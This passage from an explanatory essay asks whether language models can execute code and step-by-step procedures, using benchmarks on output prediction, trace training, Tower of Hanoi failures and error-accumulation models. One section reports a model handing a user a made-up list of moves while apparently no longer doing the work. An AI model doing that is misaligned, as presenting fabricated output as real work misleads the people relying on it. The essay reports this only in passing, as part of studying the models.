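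A problem counts as correct only if the model gets every prediction for it right. LiveCodeBench problems had 14.6 tests on average, so a model that got each prediction right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would get a whole problem right only about 64% of the time. Mistakes probably cluster in the harder programs, in which case o1's accuracy on a single test was below 97%, though it can't have been below 64%. HumanEval problems had only 6.9 tests on average. The extra tests could account for all of GPT-4o-mini's drop from HumanEval to LiveCodeBench, but for very little of o1's at high effort, so the LiveCodeBench programs must have been harder for o1 to execute.

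Gao and colleagues removed the cases where the code was wrong, so these percentages show how often successful execution accompanied correct code. For GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval, it was a little over half the time. We would need to compare these cases with the removed ones to determine whether correct code is evidence of the ability to execute.

### A likelihood ratio from real data

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, report enough to make a rough comparison. They gave six models, mostly small or from 2024 and 2025, problems from 40 kinds of algorithmic task, such as sorting, arithmetic and finding routes through networks. The model wrote a program for each problem, simulated it and gave an answer. A computer then ran the same program. The computer's answer was right 48.8% of the time and the model's 17.4%. Combined with their figures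 for how often only one of the two was right, this gives:

| | Model's own answer right | Model's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program gave the right answer when run | 15.8% | 33.1% |
| Program gave a wrong answer when run | 1.6% | 49.5% |

The model's program was right about 91% of the time when the model's own answer was right, and about 40% of the time when that answer was wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.3, so a correct program should raise one's belief from 17% to 32% that the model also got the answer by simulation.

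Even a ratio of 2.3 is probably too high. A model that perfectly simulates a faulty program will get a wrong answer, and its answer counts as a failed simulation in this table. The figures also pool strong and weak models and easy and hard problems. An easy problem makes both the program and the simulation more likely to succeed, so some of the association would exist even if neither ability helped the other. For a single model on problems of equal difficulty, the ratio could be closer to 1.

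### Code from other models

In the *ReMind* study, all five programs for a given problem passed the same tests, but every model was most accurate at predicting what its own programs did. DeepSeek-V3 showed the largest difference, falling from 85.5% on its own HumanEval programs to about half on the others.

A model may predict the output of its own code more reliably than that of other models' code because its own code is more familiar, using the names, idioms and methods that the model finds most probable. To test this, Gao and colleagues had each model rewrite the other models' programs in its own way before predicting their outputs. DeepSeek-V3's score on HumanEval rose by four to eight percentage points but remained more than 20 points below its score on its own code.

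Gao and colleagues overstate this result when they treat it as proof that the drop comes mainly from a bias towards self-generated code. Rewriting can introduce new errors by changing what a program does, but style may also be only a small part of the problem. The pattern across models is inconsistent too. DeepSeek-R1 did almost as well on the programs of V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, as on its own (89.5% against 92.1%), as expected if the two have similar habits. But V3 scored only 52.6% on R1's programs.

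On LiveCodeBench the advantage for V3's own code shrank to between 6 and 12 points. The gap may be larger on HumanEval because that benchmark has been public since 2021, so models have had far more chance to see its problems and solutions. A model whose accuracy depends this much on who wrote the code isn't executing programs the way an interpreter does. A high score on its own code is therefore weak evidence that it can execute an unfamiliar program of the same length.

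The failures could be reduced, though. Gao and colleagues built a system in which the model predicts the outputs of several rewritten versions of a program, then checks its reasoning against a chart of the program's branches and loops. With about five model calls per problem and no further training, o1's accuracy at high reasoning effort rose from 64.0% to 80.8% on its own LiveCodeBench programs. A conventional program drew the chart, so some of the help came from outside the model, but the system never ran the code.

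### Longer runs and intermediate states

The models in the *ReMind* study are now well behind the best. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026), a benchmark, tested newer models on 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most of the programs solve competition problems, and some implement textbook algorithms. The tested models didn't write the programs, so the benchmark tests output prediction but not self-execution.

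Each case has four questions. The first two ask for the program's final output, one for an input that leads to a shorter run and one for an input that leads to a longer run. The other two ask for the values of certain variables during the longer run, one partway through a loop and one just after the loop ends.

One of the programs counts the stretches of a string of 0s and 1s that reduce to 1 under NAND, an operation that takes two bits and gives 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Reducing a stretch means combining its first two characters with NAND, combining the result with the third character, and so on until a single bit is left.

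It reads the string once from left to right and keeps two numbers. Of the stretches that end at the current character, *zeros* is how many have the value 0 and *ones* is how many have the value 1. If the next character is 0, every existing stretch becomes 1 when it is extended, and the new stretch consisting of that character alone has the value 0. If the next character is 1, every existing stretch switches its value, and the new stretch has the value 1. After each character the program adds *ones* to a running total. For the string 00110 the run is:

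| Character | Zeros | Ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The output is 9. The longer input is "01" repeated 501 times (1,002 characters), and its output is 251,502. For the question about the middle of the run, the total after 501 characters is 63,250 and *ones* is 500.

The output can be found without applying the rule 1,002 times. After one, two and three repetitions of "01", the total is 2, 6 and 12, or 1 × 2, 2 × 3 and 3 × 4. After 501 repetitions, it is 501 × 502 = 251,502. A model that spots this pattern gets the right output without executing most of the program, and with a little more work it can also get the intermediate values. A right answer here is evidence that the model understands the program, but not that it carried out the run.

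The results, counting missing answers as wrong, were:

| Model and setting | Shorter run, output | Longer run, output | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
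| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models do much better with written reasoning. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol fails more than half of the shorter runs, and the other two models almost never get an intermediate state right. Anyone who says a model can or can't execute a program therefore needs to specify whether the model may write down its steps.

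The fall from 93.0% to 77.0% may not be due to the longer run alone, as the benchmark paper warns. A different input can also take the program through other branches, produce larger numbers, or require a longer answer. In 2,397 comparisons on Python programs, 528 answers went from right to wrong with the longer input, and 147 went from wrong to right. The questions about intermediate states differ in other ways too, since they add code to the program and ask for several values in a fixed format. The paper also includes no measurement of how many of the programs the models might have seen in training.

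Even the best model fell far short of an interpreter on a set of 30 inputs to a single library routine that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, and no other setting answered any correctly.

A small pilot study in the same paper resembles the experiment in which Shojaee and colleagues put the Hanoi algorithm in the prompt. For 12 difficult programs, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a true statement about how the program's values develop, such as a recurrence. The model got 26 of 36 answers right with the statement and 24 without it. When it also had to show its reasoning, it got 24 right with or without the statement. In some answers, the model stated the recurrence correctly and then made mistakes in arithmetic or copying, which look like failures of execution rather than understanding. With only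 12 programs, however, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the statement.

OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.6 Sol. *RiskReason* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning, lists two from September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The October benchmark covers neither, so the scores of 93.0% and 77.0% do not establish a limit on what the newest models can do.

### Training on traces

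If writing and executing code draw on the same ability, training that greatly improves one should also improve the other. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team tested this while developing Code World Model, a language model described in *CWM* (2025). Most models learn about code by reading it, but this one also learned from records of code being run, called traces. For each line Python executes, a trace gives the line and the values of the local variables afterwards. Meta collected traces of more than 120 million functions.

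To find out what the traces contributed, the team trained smaller versions of the model on different mixtures of data. They measured output prediction on *CRUXEval* and practical programming on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix real problems in existing software.

| Special data in the mixture | Output prediction | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 14.6% |
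| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and records of AI agents at work | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The code changes improved programming but not execution, while the traces improved execution by 29 points and did not change programming performance. This is very nearly the pattern that would be good evidence that programming and execution are separate abilities.

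The four-point gain from code changes amounts to about 20 tasks out of 500, so it is much less certain than the gain from traces. All the models also had further training between the two measurements, which might have weakened the effect of the traces on programming. Fixing a problem in a large body of software also requires a model to find the right file and understand a bug report, so a model could become better at writing short functions without its score on SWE-bench Verified changing.

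It is well established that training on execution traces helps models predict a program's output. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, correctly predicted 37.8% of the *CRUXEval* outputs without special training, 49.3% after training to give the output directly, and about 73% after training on traces. The full-size Code World Model reached 87.7% by writing out a complete trace, and 94.3% by reasoning in ordinary language, which took more than twice as many tokens. Cook and colleagues also saw an improvement when they added examples of runs to their training data.

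Models trained on execution traces still don't run programs as reliably as an interpreter does. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) gave Meta's model programs that only shuffle the values of five variables, up to 128 times. Its accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 shuffles. It usually failed by writing down a command that wasn't the next line of the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 shuffles. So it could apply each command accurately but couldn't reliably keep track of which came next. Sussman had similar trouble while tracing the four-disk Hanoi procedure for his class.

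Errors also carry forward in more realistic software. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effect of a software change on responses to a series of requests, when each response depends on what happened before. Four current models got between 54% and 62% of the affected responses right when given the correct earlier responses, but only 23% to 33% when they relied on their own predictions.

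### Using simulated runs to write better code

Meta's experiment suggests that a model can learn to execute code without becoming a better programmer. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion, partly with the same model. They first trained models on traces that another model had rewritten as plain English explanations. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for solving competition problems and for correctly predicting the outputs of given programs.

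Afterwards the model put its predictions to use. It wrote a solution, simulated it on the example tests that came with the problem, compared the predicted outputs with the expected ones, and then either submitted the solution or revised it. No computer ran the code. The results for Code World Model on two sets of competition problems were:

| | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of its own code predicted, before this training | 57.7% | 68.6% |
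| Outputs of its own code predicted, after it | 80.2% | 86.5% |
| Problems solved, after training only to solve problems | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Problems solved, using its own simulated runs | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Problems solved, using real runs | 65.3% | 63.8% |

These percentages count each test separately, so they aren't comparable with the stricter ones in *ReMind*. With simulated runs, the model solved 2.4 and 1.3 percentage points more problems than it did when trained only to solve them, roughly half of what it could gain from real runs. When the model instead wrote several solutions and submitted the one it predicted would pass the most tests, it did 2 to 8 points better than with a single solution.

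The procedure helped only models that had learned to simulate. When Maimon and colleagues tried it on the original Code World Model, the share of problems it solved on the first attempt fell by 4.8 percentage points on one problem set and 7.4 on the other. Qwen3-32B's share fell even more. These models often mispredicted the outputs and did not use the feedback.

The model appears to have gained from checking its programs rather than from writing better first drafts, though the paper's title could suggest the latter. On CodeContests, 57.8% of its initial solutions passed the full set of tests, compared with 60.8% for the model trained only to solve problems. Revision then repaired 10.4% of all solutions and broke 5.0%, for a final score of 63.2%. The comparison of first drafts is imperfect, since a model that will revise its work later may produce weaker first drafts.

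That makes the two training results compatible. Practice at execution gives a model a way to find its own mistakes. This helps if the model has a chance to use it, but it doesn't automatically improve the programs the model writes.

### How separate the two abilities are

Gu and colleagues found that, among models without specialised later training, those that wrote better programs also tended to predict outputs better. This pattern did not hold for models trained specifically to write code. WizardCoder 34B, which was trained on output from OpenAI's models, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, compared with 53.7% for the model it was based on, but was no better at predicting outputs. Phi-1 beat most of the larger models at writing functions but was among the worst at predicting what functions return.

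This fits the evidence from Meta. Larger models and more general training improve both writing and executing programs, but training aimed at one ability can leave the other almost unchanged. How well a model writes programs is therefore a rough guide to how well it executes them when comparing ordinary models of different sizes. It is a poor guide once developers have trained for one ability in particular, and most developers now train heavily on programming tasks.

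The gap between writing code and predicting what it does has also become much smaller for short runs. A reasoning model like o1 could already predict nearly everything its own HumanEval programs did, and GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicts more than nine in ten shorter runs of much larger programs that it didn't write. If such a model writes a short function, it can probably also work through the function on a small input. The evidence for this comes from the model's record on execution tests, and the function itself adds little.

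A model's ability to write a program is weaker evidence that it can predict what the program does when the run is longer or the tester asks for more of the run. Both apply to the Tower of Hanoi, where the run is long and the Apple researchers asked for every move, not just the final result.

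## Why execution fails when the procedure is known

A model may fail to list the correct moves because it doesn't know the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by adding an algorithm to the prompt for two of their puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy did not improve on either puzzle, and it collapsed at about the same sizes as before. The models may have run out of room for the answer, stopped before they had to, made small mistakes that added up, or been unable to follow a procedure at all. These explanations have very different consequences for claim (2), that a model can execute the procedure unaided.

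### What the prompt supplied

For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained a recursive algorithm much like the five-line function, with a note to keep track of the top disk on each peg. The model could use the algorithm "as a scratchpad" but didn't have to. If it did follow the algorithm, it had to keep a record of waiting calls, which Olive's rule avoids.

In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty space between them. They have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The algorithm that Shojaee and colleagues supplied for this puzzle is a backtracking search. It tries each possible move, continues from the new position, and goes back when it gets stuck. They write that with the algorithm in the prompt "the model only needs to execute the prescribed steps", but those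 steps include the dead ends and can far outnumber the moves in the solution. The result for Checker Jumping is therefore weak evidence that models can't follow a known procedure, because the prompt didn't give them a rule for choosing the right moves.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a better procedure, which was to avoid any move that creates one of a few recognisable losing positions. A player who follows this procedure never has to backtrack. Models still failed on large puzzles, mostly because they miscopied the board after choosing a correct move.

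### Running out of room

Lawsen's corrected estimate is that 64,000 tokens can hold the moves for 12 to 13 disks. At ten tokens per move, twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, so the practical limit is twelve. Lawsen acknowledges that most of the models collapsed before nine disks.

The written reasoning also counts toward the 64,000-token limit, and the Apple prompt required models to include a complete list of moves for every solution they considered. Even so, the limit leaves room for about 25 complete lists with eight disks. With ten disks, only six fit, and the limit could begin to matter.

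If a model runs out of room for its output, claim (2) is false at that output limit and untested at a larger one. But the limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro began to fail at about the same size even when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time.

### Deciding to stop

Lawsen also suggests that models misjudge how much they can write and stop too soon. Stopping early would shorten a list of moves without making any of them wrong, but with eight disks the first wrong move usually came around move 40 of 255.

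A model could also stop working carefully but still give an answer, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when it gave Chan a made-up list. The Apple results contain two possible signs of this. One is the drop in written reasoning near the point of collapse. The other is that, at sizes where every model failed, the versions without written reasoning sometimes made more correct moves before their first mistake than the reasoning versions did. That would be odd if the reasoning models had been checking each move.

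Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found a similar decline in effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle became too hard for it. Each request was for only a few moves, so saving space can't fully explain the decline.

Failures of this kind are weak evidence for or against claim (2). Pushkin and Abbé address this by requiring the model to give the position after every move as well as the move itself, so a reader can see whether the model attempted the run, and whether it chose the wrong move or updated the position incorrectly.

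### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability p, that its mistakes are independent of one another, and that it never corrects one. It then gets two moves right with probability p × p, and T moves right with probability p^T. Step accuracy is the probability p that one step is correct. Horizon length is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls below a set level s, usually one half. Setting p^T equal to s and taking logarithms gives:

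horizon length = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show how much a small improvement in step accuracy can matter. With s at one half, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, 99.9% gives 693, and 99.99% gives 6,931. The improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would be barely visible in a test of single steps, but it multiplies the horizon by ten.

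For the Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99.9% step accuracy | Step accuracy needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| 7 | 127 | 88.1% | 99.46% |
| 8 | 255 | 77.5% | 99.73% |
| 9 | 511 | 60.0% | 99.86% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 35.9% | 99.93% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 12.9% | 99.97% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 99.98% |

If slips explain the failures, claim (2) is a matter of degree. The model can execute the procedure up to some number of disks, with a probability determined by its step accuracy, and it doesn't lose the ability at any particular size.

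The table also shows why a sudden collapse in accuracy is poor evidence that a model isn't following a procedure. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. A program checked each answer and counted only fully valid solutions. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then dropped, often by more than 50%. They hypothesized that accuracy would decline gradually if a model were genuinely reasoning algorithmically, but collapse abruptly if it were matching patterns.

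A model that applies the correct rule with 99.9% accuracy at every move can see its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi fall from 60% to 13% when the puzzle grows by two disks. Utsho and colleagues write that the success rate should be roughly the accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves, which predicts the abrupt drop. They also report two more informative findings: longer reasoning did not reliably make answers more accurate, and improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

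Lawsen rejects the p^T argument because it assumes that models can't recognise their limits and adapt. That is a fair objection to treating long tasks as impossible, since a model that checks its work or writes a program instead can succeed more often than p^T. But the Apple test didn't allow programs, and the models rarely corrected their lists at the larger sizes.

### Whether randomness causes the slips

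A language model normally chooses each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always outputs the most probable token. If random choices caused the wrong moves, setting the temperature to zero should prevent them.

Shojaee and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi with the model always choosing the most probable token. It failed at eight disks, where it had succeeded in 18.2% of attempts at the normal, more random setting. The most probable token must therefore have been wrong at some point, and randomness had sometimes helped.

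This is weaker evidence than it appears. At temperature zero, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, and there is only one standard eight-disk puzzle, so the result amounts to about one attempt. A single failure is unsurprising when more than four in five attempts failed anyway. Even many such failures would not rule out slips, because a network can compute a wrong move without any random choice.

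### Testing for a constant error rate

A rough check against the Apple data suggests that step accuracy is not constant. If it were constant and the first error came at move 40 on average, each move would have a 1 in 40 chance of error, for a step accuracy of 0.975. A 31-move run would then succeed 0.975^31, or 46%, of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to perfect on the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves.

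The exact position of the first error hardly matters. Elsewhere in the paper, Shojaee and colleagues put it at around move 50, which would predict 53% success at five disks. If the reported positions are medians rather than averages, the predictions rise to 58% and 65%. Even a single failure in 25 attempts at five disks would mean an error rate of about 0.13% per move, a nineteenth of the 1 in 40 rate.

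The early moves of the larger puzzle aren't harder in themselves, since the first 31 moves for eight disks are the five-disk solution with two pegs swapped. The model might have made these moves correctly and begun to fail soon afterwards. But if only position in the list mattered, the first error should come at about the same move with any larger number of disks. It typically came around move 100 with ten disks, and sometimes before move 50 with twelve. The error rate must therefore depend on the size of the puzzle, and it doesn't simply rise with each added disk.

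Shojaee and colleagues take the earlier failures at twelve disks as a sign that models apply their strategies inconsistently. Chance may explain some of them. With a constant error rate of 1 in 70 moves, a tenth of attempts would fail by move 7 and another tenth would get past move 160. Models may also reason less about larger puzzles, which would probably lead to more mistakes on the same moves.

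DeepSeek-R1's results fit a constant error rate per move better. Its 18.2% success rate on eight disks, which take 255 moves, implies that it gets each move right 99.3% of the time. At that rate, it would solve nine disks 3.3% of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts, so slips alone would produce roughly the collapse seen at nine disks.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required the model to execute steps but not to plan them. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn the model received one or more of these words, which determined the numbers it had to look up and add to a running total.

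In the first version, models received one word per turn and had to answer without written reasoning. Nearly all of them got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error.

Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers, and when they only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Knowing how to do each part was therefore not enough to carry out the whole procedure reliably.

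Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the fall wasn't just one mistake carried forward. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of errors and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make a new one. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most probable way, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to contain another.

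Larger models were more accurate after long histories, but not after histories full of errors. On turn 100, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when every earlier answer was correct, but became less accurate when the researchers inserted mistakes into the history.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer. They were as accurate on turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. They also had no access to their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers, so they may have treated each turn as a new problem.

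The effect can only partly explain a Hanoi failure. The Apple simulator stopped at the first wrong move, and the list contains no earlier errors for the model to imitate. The reasoning before the list often contained errors, because on the harder puzzles Claude 3.7 Sonnet went through many wrong solutions and often settled on an early one. The Qwen3 result doesn't show whether written reasoning protects a model from the effect of errors in that same reasoning.

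In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once, let it reason in writing, and looked for the longest list it could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate, it would have got about 99.99% of steps right.

That is more steps than an eleven-disk Tower of Hanoi requires, but numbers can be added in any order or in groups, while each Hanoi move depends on the position left by the one before. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test with multiplication of two-by-two matrices (grids of numbers), which is believed to be harder to do in parallel. Even the largest models couldn't multiply two matrices without written reasoning, but they could multiply many more with it.

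For claim (2), these results point to slips more than to a general inability to follow instructions. Writing out the steps again made a large difference. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 could not add even six numbers in one turn, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, could execute more than 100 steps.

### A law with two parameters

In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli offer another reason why the error rate isn't constant. At each step of a repetitive task, a model should attend to only a few earlier tokens. If it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones, the inaccuracies can accumulate as the text gets longer. The model outputs a wrong token only when their combined effect passes a threshold, because below it the correct token is still the closest match.

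They represent the combined error by q random quantities, one for each direction in which the output might plausibly go wrong. Each has an average of zero and a typical size that grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The model succeeds if the sum of their squares stays below the threshold. The resulting law has two parameters, q and a noise level r. When q = 2 it takes a simple form:

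accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

This curve has a different shape from p^T. In the following invented example, both give an even chance of success at 100 steps:

| Steps | Constant error rate | Two-parameter law, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 100% |
| 31 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 255 | 17% | 10% |

Under the two-parameter law, a model can be almost perfect on short runs and unreliable on runs a few times longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed roughly this pattern between 31 and 255 moves. A constant error rate can't produce such a sharp change.

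Raju and Netrapalli tested the law on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they used ten disks throughout and varied how many of the first moves the model had to list. They labelled the disks at random rather than by size, so a memorised list would be wrong. The prompt also supplied a rule for choosing the disk from the move number in binary. Move 6, for example, is 110, and its last 1 is second from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves.

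Accuracy still fell as the list got longer, and the law fitted the decline. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the decline comes from small random errors accumulating, not from a failure of reasoning. Their experiment tests execution better than the Apple one because the rule gives the disk for any move directly, so the model doesn't have to remember a list of pending calls.

The good fit is weaker evidence for their explanation of the errors. A curve with two adjustable parameters can match many declines, and the researchers didn't look inside the models for the noise they describe. They also report that the data fit about as well if they assume the errors grow more slowly with length, which would change what q means.

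The law failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added two long numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they gave it a specific procedure for combining the digits and avoided the word "addition", its accuracy followed the law. A model that knows a procedure may therefore use a different one unless the prompt prevents it. If it does use a different one, its errors are weak evidence of how well it executes the procedure it knows.

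How a prompt lays out the steps also affects how well a model executes them. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that 352 becomes 3x² + 5x + 2, which labels each digit's place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Pro model did with an ordinary prompt. So whether claim (2) is true of a model can depend on the notation it uses.

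### Following an unfamiliar procedure

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on procedures they could not have memorised. Each procedure began with two numbers and contained between 5 and 95 steps of simple arithmetic, such as "S5 = S4 − S2". The models had to work through the steps in order and give the final value. Their average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95.

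We can't infer any one model's step accuracy from these averages. A single model with a constant error rate and 63% accuracy at 5 steps would succeed at 95 steps about once in 6,500 attempts. The average at 95 steps is much higher, at 20%, because it combines weak models that fail almost immediately with strong ones that can finish long procedures. On one of the easier problem sets, with procedures of 5 to 95 steps, DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 99.3% of its answers. On the same set, a small model with 7 billion parameters did so in 31.2% of the answers where it showed any working.

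Some problems were also harder than "simple arithmetic" suggests, because repeated multiplication produced values as large as 10^190 and answers had to match to three decimal places. But even when every value stayed below 100, average accuracy fell from about 60% on the shortest procedures to 34% on the longest, so the size of the values doesn't fully explain the errors.

Panda and colleagues also checked the steps written by the ten models that usually showed them. These models completed an average of 89% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, but only 28% of a 95-step procedure. The first error was most often an arithmetic mistake. But longer procedures also changed the kinds of mistakes models made: errors in keeping track of the procedure, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% of first errors to 36.3%.

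Many failures had little to do with execution. At 95 steps, 43% of the errors occurred because the model gave no answer in the required format. The instructions were also confusing because they asked for all the intermediate steps and then said the output must contain only the final answer. In one example, the small model Mistral-7B answered 12, worked through every step correctly to reach 8, and then answered 12 again, so it could execute that procedure but didn't use the result.

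A complete-looking set of steps doesn't prove that the model carried out the procedure. Among outputs with the right number of steps, only 36.9% had every step correct. Some of the others contained only the repeated instructions, with no calculations.

Some of the smaller models failed even on short procedures, so inability is a reasonable explanation for their failures. For the strongest models, claim (2) holds at nearly 100 steps on the easier problems. Panda and colleagues ran all the models at temperature zero, so the errors across 55,000 problems also show that models make many mistakes in execution even without random sampling, which the Apple test with DeepSeek-R1 could not establish.

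### One checked step at a time

If slips are the main problem, catching each one before the next step should help. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the run into single steps and used a separate model call for each. According to Pushkin and Abbé, the method discards suspicious answers and repeats the call until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes.

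Voting can turn moderate step accuracy into very high accuracy. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, all the wrong votes agree with one another, and the first answer to lead by k votes wins. The right answer then wins with probability:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If a model gets each step right with probability 0.92 and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins 99.93% of the time. With a required lead of seven, it loses about four times in 100 million, and a million-step run has a 96% chance of containing no errors. Without voting, the model would have about an even chance of completing eight steps without an error.

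This success is strong evidence that the model could follow the rule at each step. It doesn't establish claim (2) for a million moves, because the model never had to keep track of its place in a long run. An ordinary program passed the position from one call to the next and counted the votes.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Otherwise, extra votes make the result worse. In the same formula, a step accuracy of 0.4 gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning with a lead of three, and only 5.5% with a lead of seven.

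Pushkin and Abbé found steps like this in Checker Jumping. They gave models the rule for choosing moves and asked for each step separately. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got any given step wrong at most 8% of the time. On Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but with twelve or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini failed on a few steps more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with fifteen. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so they weren't simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

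The models usually chose the right move on these steps but wrote out the new board incorrectly. When a long row of identical checkers changed by one, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest, but didn't test, that numbering the checkers might help, since models copy the numbered disks in the Tower of Hanoi more reliably.

A model can therefore execute almost every step correctly and still have almost no chance of completing the run. Even an error on a hard step doesn't always show that the model is unable to do it. On its hardest step with fifteen checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that position. When it started one step earlier and predicted several steps in a row, it got the same step right 74% of the time. When it started two steps earlier, it was right every time.

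Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, uses this. If repeated answers to a single step disagree, the model predicts eight steps ahead from the current position and from the one before it. The method discards predictions that contradict the moves already made, then takes a vote among the rest. On puzzles with twelve checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate was 16% with ordinary voting and 56% with LEAD. With thirteen of each, which takes 195 moves, LEAD solved 76% of the puzzles and used about seven million tokens on each. This is evidence that o4-mini can find the right step if it gets enough attempts from different starting points, but not that it could get through the 195 moves alone, because a program outside the model decided when to try again and which answer to keep.

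## Whether written steps show what the model computed

Marcus and the Apple researchers ask for worked steps because a model can recall a program without being able to follow it. Correct steps are better evidence of execution than a written function. But claim (3), that the model executed the procedure on this occasion, and claim (4), that its internal computation has the form of the program, concern how the model produced its answer. Written steps do not establish either claim because they, like the program, are output that a model could produce in more than one way.

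### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold its side of any hour-long conversation. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a team of programmers lists them all and keeps those in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further remark, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

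Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is any good at chess. Block claims that some processes rule out intelligence, however good the behaviour they produce. He doesn't conclude that intelligence requires one particular process, since Martians might process information very differently from us and still be intelligent.

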